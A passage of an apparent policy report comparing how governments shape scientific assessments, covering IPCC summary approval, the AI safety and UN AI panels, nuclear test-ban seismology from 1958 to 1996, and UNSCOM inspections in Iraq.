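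The co-chairs replied eleven days later, in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), that the authors had agreed to the final text and that it remained scientifically credible. Both accounts can be right. The authors could vouch for every remaining sentence, but at one in the morning, rejecting the cuts quite possibly meant losing the whole section. Stavins and the co-chairs agreed that the full chapter still contained the deleted material. In a second post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins added that governments had only cut material from the section, never added any.

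### The argument about what had gone wrong

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by mitigation report authors. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi printed deleted material and argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard 2014) quotes Victor as ideally wanting a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists. He couldn't imagine governments agreeing to that, and suggested looking to national assessments for plain statements on controversial subjects.

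Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha took the opposite view in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They argued that governments own the summary because they have approved it, which distinguishes the IPCC's work from the many technical reports that governments can ignore. They also rejected the idea that choosing how to group countries is purely scientific, and wanted scientists and officials to talk more, and earlier. Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Minx proposed a division of labour. Scientists would be mapmakers who set out the routes to different climate goals and their consequences, and politicians would be navigators who chose between them. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer warned that the IPCC would become less relevant to policy if it could not get assessments of past policies into its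 approved summaries.

Victor thought earlier talks could not have saved the figures, because the working group had received 38,000 comments and almost none of them hinted at the fight to come. But there were other warnings. Governments had clashed over categories of countries when they agreed the report's outline. In March 2014, weeks before Berlin, several developing countries had opposed similar income groups in the summary on climate impacts, and that session had removed them. Earlier talks might have produced a grouping with fewer technical faults, but it is doubtful that governments would have agreed to it, since they deadlocked in 2022, when the dispute could no longer have been a surprise.

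Delegates in Berlin also argued about officials who do both scientific and diplomatic work. A committee on conflicts of interest had asked outside advisers whether members of the IPCC's elected leadership could also sit on delegations to the climate talks. The advisers found an inherent conflict, since governments nominate these people, and recommended fuller disclosure. The committee went further and held that leaders should stay out of negotiations that use IPCC findings. Some delegations rejected the finding, and one objection was that a developing country with few experts cannot spare one for each job.

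Hughes's portraits of two long-serving delegates suggest why a ban would lose something. David Warrilow headed the British delegation and was also a lead EU negotiator on scientific questions in the UNFCCC. Delegates trusted his knowledge of the science and often asked him to chair contact groups. Mohammad Al Sabban, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator and an adviser to its petroleum minister, became notorious for delaying approval. Both men had two jobs, so how they used them seems to have depended largely on their governments' aims.

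### Does approval dilute the science?

Berlin could have been an exception. Katharine Mach and three colleagues tested the wider pattern in *Science Advances* in 2016, using computer-aided text analysis on eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. They compared at least an initial and a final draft of each, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* They also followed one summary through every stage of revision. The text usually grew, by 17 to 53% according to figures Hughes cites from the study, but politically sensitive text could shrink, according to Carnegie Science. In the summary the team followed throughout, most changes came before the final session and mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes during the session tended to add examples and policy relevance. The finished summaries were as easy to read as comparable documents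 by professional editors.

This is good evidence against the idea that delegates mainly make the prose worse. One of the four researchers, Chris Field, had also co-chaired the working group on impacts, and called the approval process "a little jewel". The evidence is weaker on dilution, because a text can become longer and clearer while losing its most awkward finding. Added length can also make a message harder to find. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval session, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be harder to circulate.

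Some critics think government approval makes the summaries more extreme. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* presents work by Galiani and colleagues, who had three large language models score climate texts. The models scored the approved summaries as more extreme than the technical summaries behind them, which would be surprising if governments mostly weakened the text. But any short summary tends to select the most striking results, and the scores don't account for paragraphs that delegates removed. The scores and the deletions are compatible if approval leaves the general findings on warming strong and mainly removes statements about which countries are responsible.

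Individual edits fit that reading. The 2014 draft said that reducing fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions "at negative social cost", meaning society would gain even before counting the climate benefit. Saudi Arabia and others wanted the text to cover other subsidies too. The final version refers to subsidies for "GHG-related activities in various sectors" (GHG is greenhouse gas) and no longer mentions the gain. Models of biased senders predict this sort of broad wording.

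Governments sometimes fail to block a finding, even when it directly affects their interests. In 2013 the summary on physical science introduced a near-linear relation between total carbon dioxide emissions and temperature, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any limit on warming. *Changing climate change*, a study of the concept, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and that it was among the last parts of the summary to win approval. The scientists who wrote the relevant chapter had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared support from the literature for each sentence. A physical relation with strong evidence was probably easier to defend than a choice of how to group countries.

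### Does approval bind governments?

Despite his frustration, Stavins thought it "hardly trivial" that every government had agreed through the IPCC that climate change is real, human-caused and dangerous. An oil exporter has good reason to resist such a statement and could have delayed it for days, so its consent is persuasive. Readers can infer much less from an omission, since a finding may be left out because the science is uncertain or because one delegation disliked it. Victor calls the IPCC "an inherently conservative body", and in effect its summaries include only what all governments will accept.

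The reservations from Berlin suggest that delegates take endorsement seriously. They had already succeeded in removing the income groups from the summary, but several still stated in writing that they would not consider themselves bound by the same groups in the chapters.

Governments do not always stand by the IPCC findings they approve. At the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier. A delegate's approval also does not mean that politicians at home have learned the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that British legislators misjudged a central message of an assessment their government had approved. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck treats government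 ownership as a key part of the IPCC's perceived success, but warns that approval is less of a joint effort than it first appears.

On balance, the charge of dilution holds for the parts of the summaries that directly concern negotiations, but not for the general findings. Approval also did less harm than it might have because the deleted material remained in the chapters, which anyone can read, though few people do. In an essay in *The Philosophers' Magazine (2014)*, one of the authors, a philosopher, recommended the longer Technical Summary as more reliable and regretted that its name puts readers off.

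### The seventh assessment and the American withdrawal

In the current assessment, governments have disagreed mainly about the schedule. Many want all three working-group reports ready for the 2028 Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want more time to review the drafts. Each side says its timetable would do more to include developing countries. They had not settled the question at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, or by the end of that year, when the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that the Panel had agreed only on a measure to let work continue in 2026.

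Climate Analytics (2025) accused some larger developing countries of stalling in Hangzhou, where the meeting overran by more than a day and many small delegations left before it ended. Climate Analytics is hardly neutral, since members of its staff have sat on the delegation of a small island state. *Delays and Disagreements* (Merner, 2025) also describes delegates weakening scientific language at the meeting. Whatever the motives, delay is an effective form of influence, because a report that appears after the stocktake can't affect it, even if no government has changed the text.

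The United States did not attend the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, played this down in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, saying that about 60 member countries miss each meeting. Funding was a bigger worry, because the working group on mitigation had an American co-chair and a rich country normally pays for the support staff of the co-chair it supplies. Skea could not recall a comparable situation.

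In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC. Under the IPCC's rules any member of the UN or of the World Meteorological Organization is a member, so in practice withdrawal means that the United States stops attending and contributing. Its veto gave it a reason to attend only while it cared what the reports contained. American scientists can still take part, because observer organisations may nominate authors. Approval may even become easier with one fewer large power involved, but an approved summary will no longer show that the American government agreed to it, and much of the value of approval lies in the consent of reluctant governments.

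### Two AI panels without a veto

People often compare the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the IPCC, but governments do not approve the text of either. The UK institute is the report's secretariat, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is its chair. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains. The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. Governments appoint its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any one nationality. The members write an annual summary for a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

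| | IPCC summaries | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Elected bureau, largely from nominees | The chair | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' power over the text | Line-by-line approval by consensus | Comments through nominees | None |
| United States in 2026 | Withdrawing | Declined to back the second report | Voted against the list of members |
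| China in 2026 | Takes part | Has a nominee on the advisory panel | Voted for the list of members |

About 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second, in February 2026. That same month the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and most of America's allies voted in favour.

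Delegates cannot delete a chart of AI capabilities by country from either report. Speed also matters, because the IPCC's procedure takes five years or more and would be useless for AI models that developers replace within months. But backing one of these reports commits a government to very little. Neither China nor the United States has had to agree to any sentence about its own companies' models, and either can dismiss an unwelcome finding as the opinion of the scientists who wrote it. The UK institute's role as secretariat also gives doubtful readers one particular government to suspect, which the IPCC's procedure does not.

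## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

American and Soviet scientists argued for three decades about how well seismometers could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Like the delegates who approve IPCC summaries, they represented governments with a stake in the answer. But any country could measure what they were arguing about, because a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. By 1988 the two sides were measuring explosions at each other's test sites. By 1996 scientists from both blocs had designed most of the seismic network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

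In the 1950s the United States wanted a monitoring system in place before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviet Union took this to mean a treaty would follow, while the United States meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

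### The Conference of Experts

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later declassified, Scoville called the conference in effect a meeting between the USSR and the West. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said his experts would need no political guidance, and his department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

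Everyone agreed that tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect. Underground tests were harder because they produce seismic waves much like those of earthquakes, and the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a ban, had announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected Rainier. After seismologists protested, it changed the figure to 2,300 miles, although the Alaskan recording behind the new figure was hard to tell from background noise.

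The only accepted way to recognise an explosion was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first fall at some. Western experts pointed out that a station's operators could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

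The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a version of his scheme with 170 to 180 posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

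The experts did not settle what to do about the remaining 10% of events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto. Even so, the report had an immediate diplomatic effect. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not resume its own.

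### The new data of 1959

The United States conducted several more underground tests in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that these tests showed the network could identify 90% of events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100.

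Soon afterwards Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who opposed a ban, presented a theory called decoupling. He argued that a country could set off a bomb in a large underground cavity and weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

The Soviets treated all this as an attempt to escape the 1958 agreement. For months they refused to consider the Hardtack data, saying that the Americans had not used the seismometers the experts had specified. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat. They had also begun to distrust neutral observers. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, they asked how they could be sure that international staff would not falsely accuse the Soviet Union or cover up for the West.

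Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 and argued over the same recordings. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the dispute from the verbatim records. Much of the argument concerned seismic magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which each whole step is a tenfold increase in wave amplitude. Each side fitted its own formula for the magnitude, M, of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons.

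| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Larger earthquakes each year | 25,000 | 3,000 |

A difference of half a magnitude matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Under the American formula, a monitoring network would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from eight times as many earthquakes as under the Soviet one. The formulas differed because the Americans used readings that the Soviets left out as unreliable, including all those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where seismic waves are weak. Each side had an argument for its choice, which also suited its government's position.

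Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Even Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, presented the decoupling theory alongside Latter. Bad news from a supporter ought to be unusually persuasive, and after several meetings the Soviets did concede that the theory was sound, though they said nobody had shown it would work in practice. The records contain no sign that the Americans were ordered to disagree. Senior officials had, however, given them broad terms of reference, asking them to revise the 1958 estimates in light of the new data.

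The Americans were much too pessimistic. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Neither side was right about the disputed formula. A relation that seismologists published for Nevada in 1981 gives a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two positions.

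American caution had some basis, though. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth from their readings at about 130 kilometres, a depth that would have counted as proof of an earthquake under Soviet proposals.

In 1962 American scientists corrected their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. The United States also reduced the number of inspections it demanded on Soviet territory from 20 a year to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. A treaty also needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that President Kennedy could have got a complete ban through Congress even if he had agreed on a number with Khrushchev. In 1963 the three nuclear powers in the talks agreed to ban tests in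 the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The test ban diplomacy greatly benefited seismology. In the early 1960s the US Defense Department increased government funding for seismological research more than thirtyfold. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. The network's earthquake records also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

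### Why a legal test could look illegal

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. Soviet scientists reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter did not believe them, "because they have not given any confirmatory details". The Soviet scientists were roughly right, and the blast was early evidence that explosions of the same size produce stronger signals in some places than in others. The first clear sign of this from American tests came in December 1961, when the three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

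The difference became a diplomatic problem after 1974, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. To check compliance, American analysts had to convert the magnitude of each Soviet test into a yield. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, set out the method in a 1988 report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*:

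M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Seismologists work out the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, which for the Americans meant their own tests and some French ones. The correction accounts for differences in geology. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy from the main waves that seismologists measure, while the rock beneath the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits them well. Comparisons with other kinds of wave that travel closer to the surface put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

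A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in estimated yield. Richards and Zavales cite a slope, B, of 0.75 for the Soviet site, and the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces calculations that use a bias of 0.35. An analyst who ignores the bias will attribute the extra 0.35 in magnitude to a bigger bomb. This adds 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 0.467, to the logarithm of the yield, which multiplies the yield by 10^0.467, or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like one of about 440 kilotons. Separate published formulas for the two sites give a similar result, about 470 kilotons.

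In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the 150-kiloton limit, and the Carter administration later complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its yield estimates needed a bias correction. But they were worried about missing a violation, so they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. If the full correction is 0.35 magnitude units, applying half of it still makes a 150-kiloton test look like about 260 kilotons.

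Critics attacked this correction from both sides. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* said the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, since it made apparent violations disappear. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argued that its low value led American officials to allege "likely" violations repeatedly from 1981 to 1990. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was trying to show that scientists could monitor a ban, but the geology supports his side. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and several kinds of seismic wave all pointed to hot rock under Nevada, and government panels raised the correction several times over the following decade.

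Officials also exaggerated the importance of random error. They described American yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error, and each further test would increase its risk of being caught.

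The agency's *Executive Summary* counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, that might appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Applying the same method to American tests gave about the same number. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour Moscow, also found the Soviet pattern consistent with the limit. Their finding should have carried unusual weight. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency nonetheless told Congress that violations were likely, citing the difficulty of proving compliance.

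### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

One way to settle the question of bias was to put instruments near the Soviet test site, and a private group, the NRDC, did this before either government. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the site. Soviet scientists then set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One, of about ten tons, showed up clearly 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

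In return, the Americans invited Soviet scientists to observe blasts of up to 15 tons of TNT near the Nevada test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy, watched the seismograph needle and called the result "a very good reading", according to the newspaper's *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*.

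The NRDC had the backing of the Soviet government, which had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted Washington to do the same, so its access is weaker evidence than it first appears against the argument that technical bodies need a government's backing to get access. Evidence that seismometers worked suited Soviet policy but not that of the Reagan administration, which opposed further limits on testing. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for the US Geological Survey to run 12 stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" from there. In 1988 American universities negotiated a longer-lasting network with the Soviet Academy, this time with the Geological Survey as a partner.

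### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX, a method that American scientists had developed in the 1970s. It uses an electrical cable lowered into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method required foreign inspectors to work beside a live nuclear weapon. The Soviets preferred seismometers, but said they would consider CORRTEX if it did not reveal the weapon's design.

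In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the matter by experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan, which the two foreign ministers signed in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would explode one device at its own test site, and both would measure each explosion with seismometers and with instruments beside the bomb.

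In June, each government gave the other the yields and geological details of five past tests, along with rock cores from the sites. The 1974 treaty had provided for such an exchange, but only after ratification, which had never happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described 45 Soviet personnel working in Nevada behind an orange plastic fence, near signs warning of deadly force. In Kazakhstan, Soviet inspectors searched the visitors' luggage and found that three Americans had packed soil and rock samples.

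At the Nevada explosion in August 1988, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. American officials said the test had been within it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers thousands of kilometres away had measured 140. The CORRTEX readings were within the 30% accuracy that its supporters claimed, so even the preferred method could easily make a legal test look like a violation. *Comparison of seismic and hydrodynamic yield determinations* (Sykes and Ekström, 1989) combined two seismic estimates for the second explosion, in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and got 113 kilotons.

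The White House declared CORRTEX a success that day and said the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment gave the negotiators procedures that both militaries could tolerate and explosions they could use to calibrate their seismometers, but it did not settle which method was better. The verification rules that followed included seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with bringing about ratification, on 11 December 1990. The George H. W. Bush administration had dropped the charge of "likely" violations that February and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

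Politics influenced the choice of method more than it influenced the readings. CORRTEX was useless for policing a complete ban because it requires a hole drilled beforehand and so cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior arms-control post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a ban saw such limitations "as virtues". Work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban, and van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists also welcomed it for this reason.

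The American government also refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion or the five earlier yields that the Soviet government had supplied. Soviet officials reportedly did not object to publication, although a former American negotiator told a court that the two sides had never agreed to it. For a time, the American government therefore shared more information with its main rival than with independent American seismologists. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which gave the seismologists some of the data they needed. Van der Vink and Paine could compare the published yields of four of these explosions with recordings from Norway, and the two agreed to within 30%.

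### The Group of Scientific Experts

Other governments had been working on a global network since July 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Governments from both blocs and from neutral countries sent the experts. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired the group's forty-fifth session in August 1996. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic centre, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

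The group's task was to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. It could design a network, agree on data formats and try the system out, but it could not decide whether the system was good enough for a treaty, since that depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept. Richards and Zavales think early discussions of a test ban suffered because officials kept asking scientists to answer this political question. The group could prepare a monitoring system for years without having to agree on whether anyone should stop testing.

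The group's first worldwide technical test, in 1984, mainly exchanged summary measurements, such as the arrival times and strengths of waves. In 1987 the group agreed on a more ambitious trial, which it ran in 1991. Countries also exchanged the recordings themselves, so that others could repeat the analysis. Under the mandate then in force, experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, presented national research to the group, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament.

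The group then revised its design. *GSETT 3 (1994)* describes plans for a third test that would run like a real monitoring system, quickly collecting data from around the world. The test began full operation on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the treaty. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for seismology being the most developed of the four technologies that the treaty would use. The other three detect sound waves in the air, sound waves in the oceans, and radioactive material in the air.

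The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty of them send data continuously to an international centre, and 120 supply recordings on request. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 alone to perform better than the experts of 1960 had hoped all 170 of their stations would, and to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. Extrapolating from the published formulas, we can estimate that this magnitude corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of roughly 25 tons at the Soviet site or 150 tons in Nevada. Such formulas are less reliable for small explosions, but both estimates are far below the 5,000 tons that the experts of 1958 had aimed to detect.

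The centre distributes data and analysis, but governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026), the treaty provides for an elected Executive Council of 51 countries. An on-site inspection needs 30 of their votes. This arrangement is closer to the Soviet position of 1958 than to the Western one, except that no country has a veto.

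Norway is a fairly successful example of the dual role. Its foreign ministry published NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993) and used the foreword to advertise Norway's consistent support for the group. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the centre's work responded to political as well as technical requirements. NORSAR gave a small country an influential place in the negotiations, and other scientists could check its recordings against their own.

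### Why rivals shared the data

Using the same instruments helped. In 1959 the Soviets could dismiss the American data because the seismometer did not meet the agreed specification, although the Americans replied that no existing instrument did. In 1988 both sides used both methods at both sites, which removed that excuse.

Open data mattered less than one might expect, since the two delegations of 1959 had the same recordings and still disagreed along national lines. They had almost no explosions of known yield to test their formulas against, and none on Soviet territory. The chemical blasts in Kazakhstan, the exchanged yields and the joint experiment finally gave both sides known yields for those tests.

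Neither government could keep the seismic signal from a test to itself. In 1985 a Norwegian array recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. A state gains little by hiding its recordings of an explosion that others have recorded, just as an AI safety institute gains little by hiding its results on an open-weight model. Knowing a bomb's yield also reveals little about how the bomb works. Both countries guarded their designs closely throughout the joint experiment, but rival AI institutes may find it harder to share useful results without giving away valuable secrets.

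Moscow also had political reasons for its openness. It wanted a test ban for most of this period, and its offers of access made American refusals look bad. Good seismology could not speed up a treaty when other governments wanted to keep testing. The Acronym Institute reports that France and China kept the treaty talks from finishing before 1996, because China wanted to continue its tests and France wanted to keep the option open until after its presidential election.

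The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, among them the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of the monitoring network is already running, but no country can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it enters into force.

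## Weapons inspectors and intelligence agencies in Iraq

Seismometers in Norway could detect a small Soviet nuclear test, but other governments had to rely on inspectors inside Iraq to learn what was in its warehouses. From 1991 to 1998, most of those inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council set it up in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, oversee their destruction, and check that Iraq did not build new ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the same for nuclear weapons. The Council had tied the lifting of its main sanctions to disarmament, so Iraq's oil income depended on what the inspectors reported.

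### Staff and equipment on loan

No international body had inspected a country for these weapons before, and the UN had few people who knew how. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes how UNSCOM recruited experts mainly from national defence laboratories and from the advisers at arms-control talks in Geneva. Their governments kept paying their salaries. Governments also lent aircraft, laboratories, secure radios and detection equipment, usually with crews from the same country. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM spent $25–30 million a year in cash, and the in-kind help was worth about twice as much.

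This got inspectors into the field quickly, with UNSCOM's first team reaching Iraq in June 1991, two months after the Council's decision. But most inspectors also had an employer at home. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, said in an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he knew some of his staff were leaking reports and assessments to the governments that had sent them. He added that he did not mean the Americans.

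UNSCOM also depended on governments for intelligence. They supplied coordinates and diagrams of suspected sites, and two shared satellite and aerial photographs. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew.

### What the inspectors found

*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) gave the Security Council a review panel's assessment of the inspections. UNSCOM had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and some 4,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. It had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995, and had supervised the destruction of the main factory. The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated".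 Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the panel was partly assessing its own members' work, but the others included diplomats from Russia and China, which wanted to replace UNSCOM.

Inspectors could establish some of this without spies. UNSCOM (1998) lists 48 operational missiles destroyed under its supervision, the number Iraq had declared in 1991. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) counts another 85 that Iraq kept back. In March 1992 Iraq admitted having kept banned weapons and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer.

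Intelligence was most useful for checking Iraq's claims about its weapons. According to UNMOVIC's history, satellite and aerial images revealed movements of weapons components and undeclared destruction, especially of missiles. Butler recalled U-2 photographs of about 100 Republican Guard trucks in the desert, which had left a suspected weapons site when inspectors arrived. Iraqi officials told him there had been no trucks. Photographs also showed no burial pits where Iraq said it had buried missiles, and inspectors later found the missiles elsewhere. The Washington Institute called UNSCOM's relations with governments essential because many governments knew what Iraq had tried to buy abroad.

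### From helping inspectors to spying through them

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. He described how the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization hid weapons from inspectors. Both also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening to their communications about moving weapons would also hear about his protection.

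TIME reconstructed what happened next from interviews with American officials. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and leading UNSCOM inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, and British analysts worked through thousands of hours of tapes, 99% of which were useless. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders feared that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors, so in March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed hidden automatic devices that sent recordings by satellite to the US National Security Agency.

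Each step solved a practical problem, but the last one also gave an American agency all the intercepts and UNSCOM only a selection. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, only the intercepts that bore on disarmament. One intelligence official asked TIME whether his colleagues were supposed to "put our fingers in our ears" when they overheard something interesting. They could not reasonably be expected to do so, which was a good reason not to let them run the equipment.

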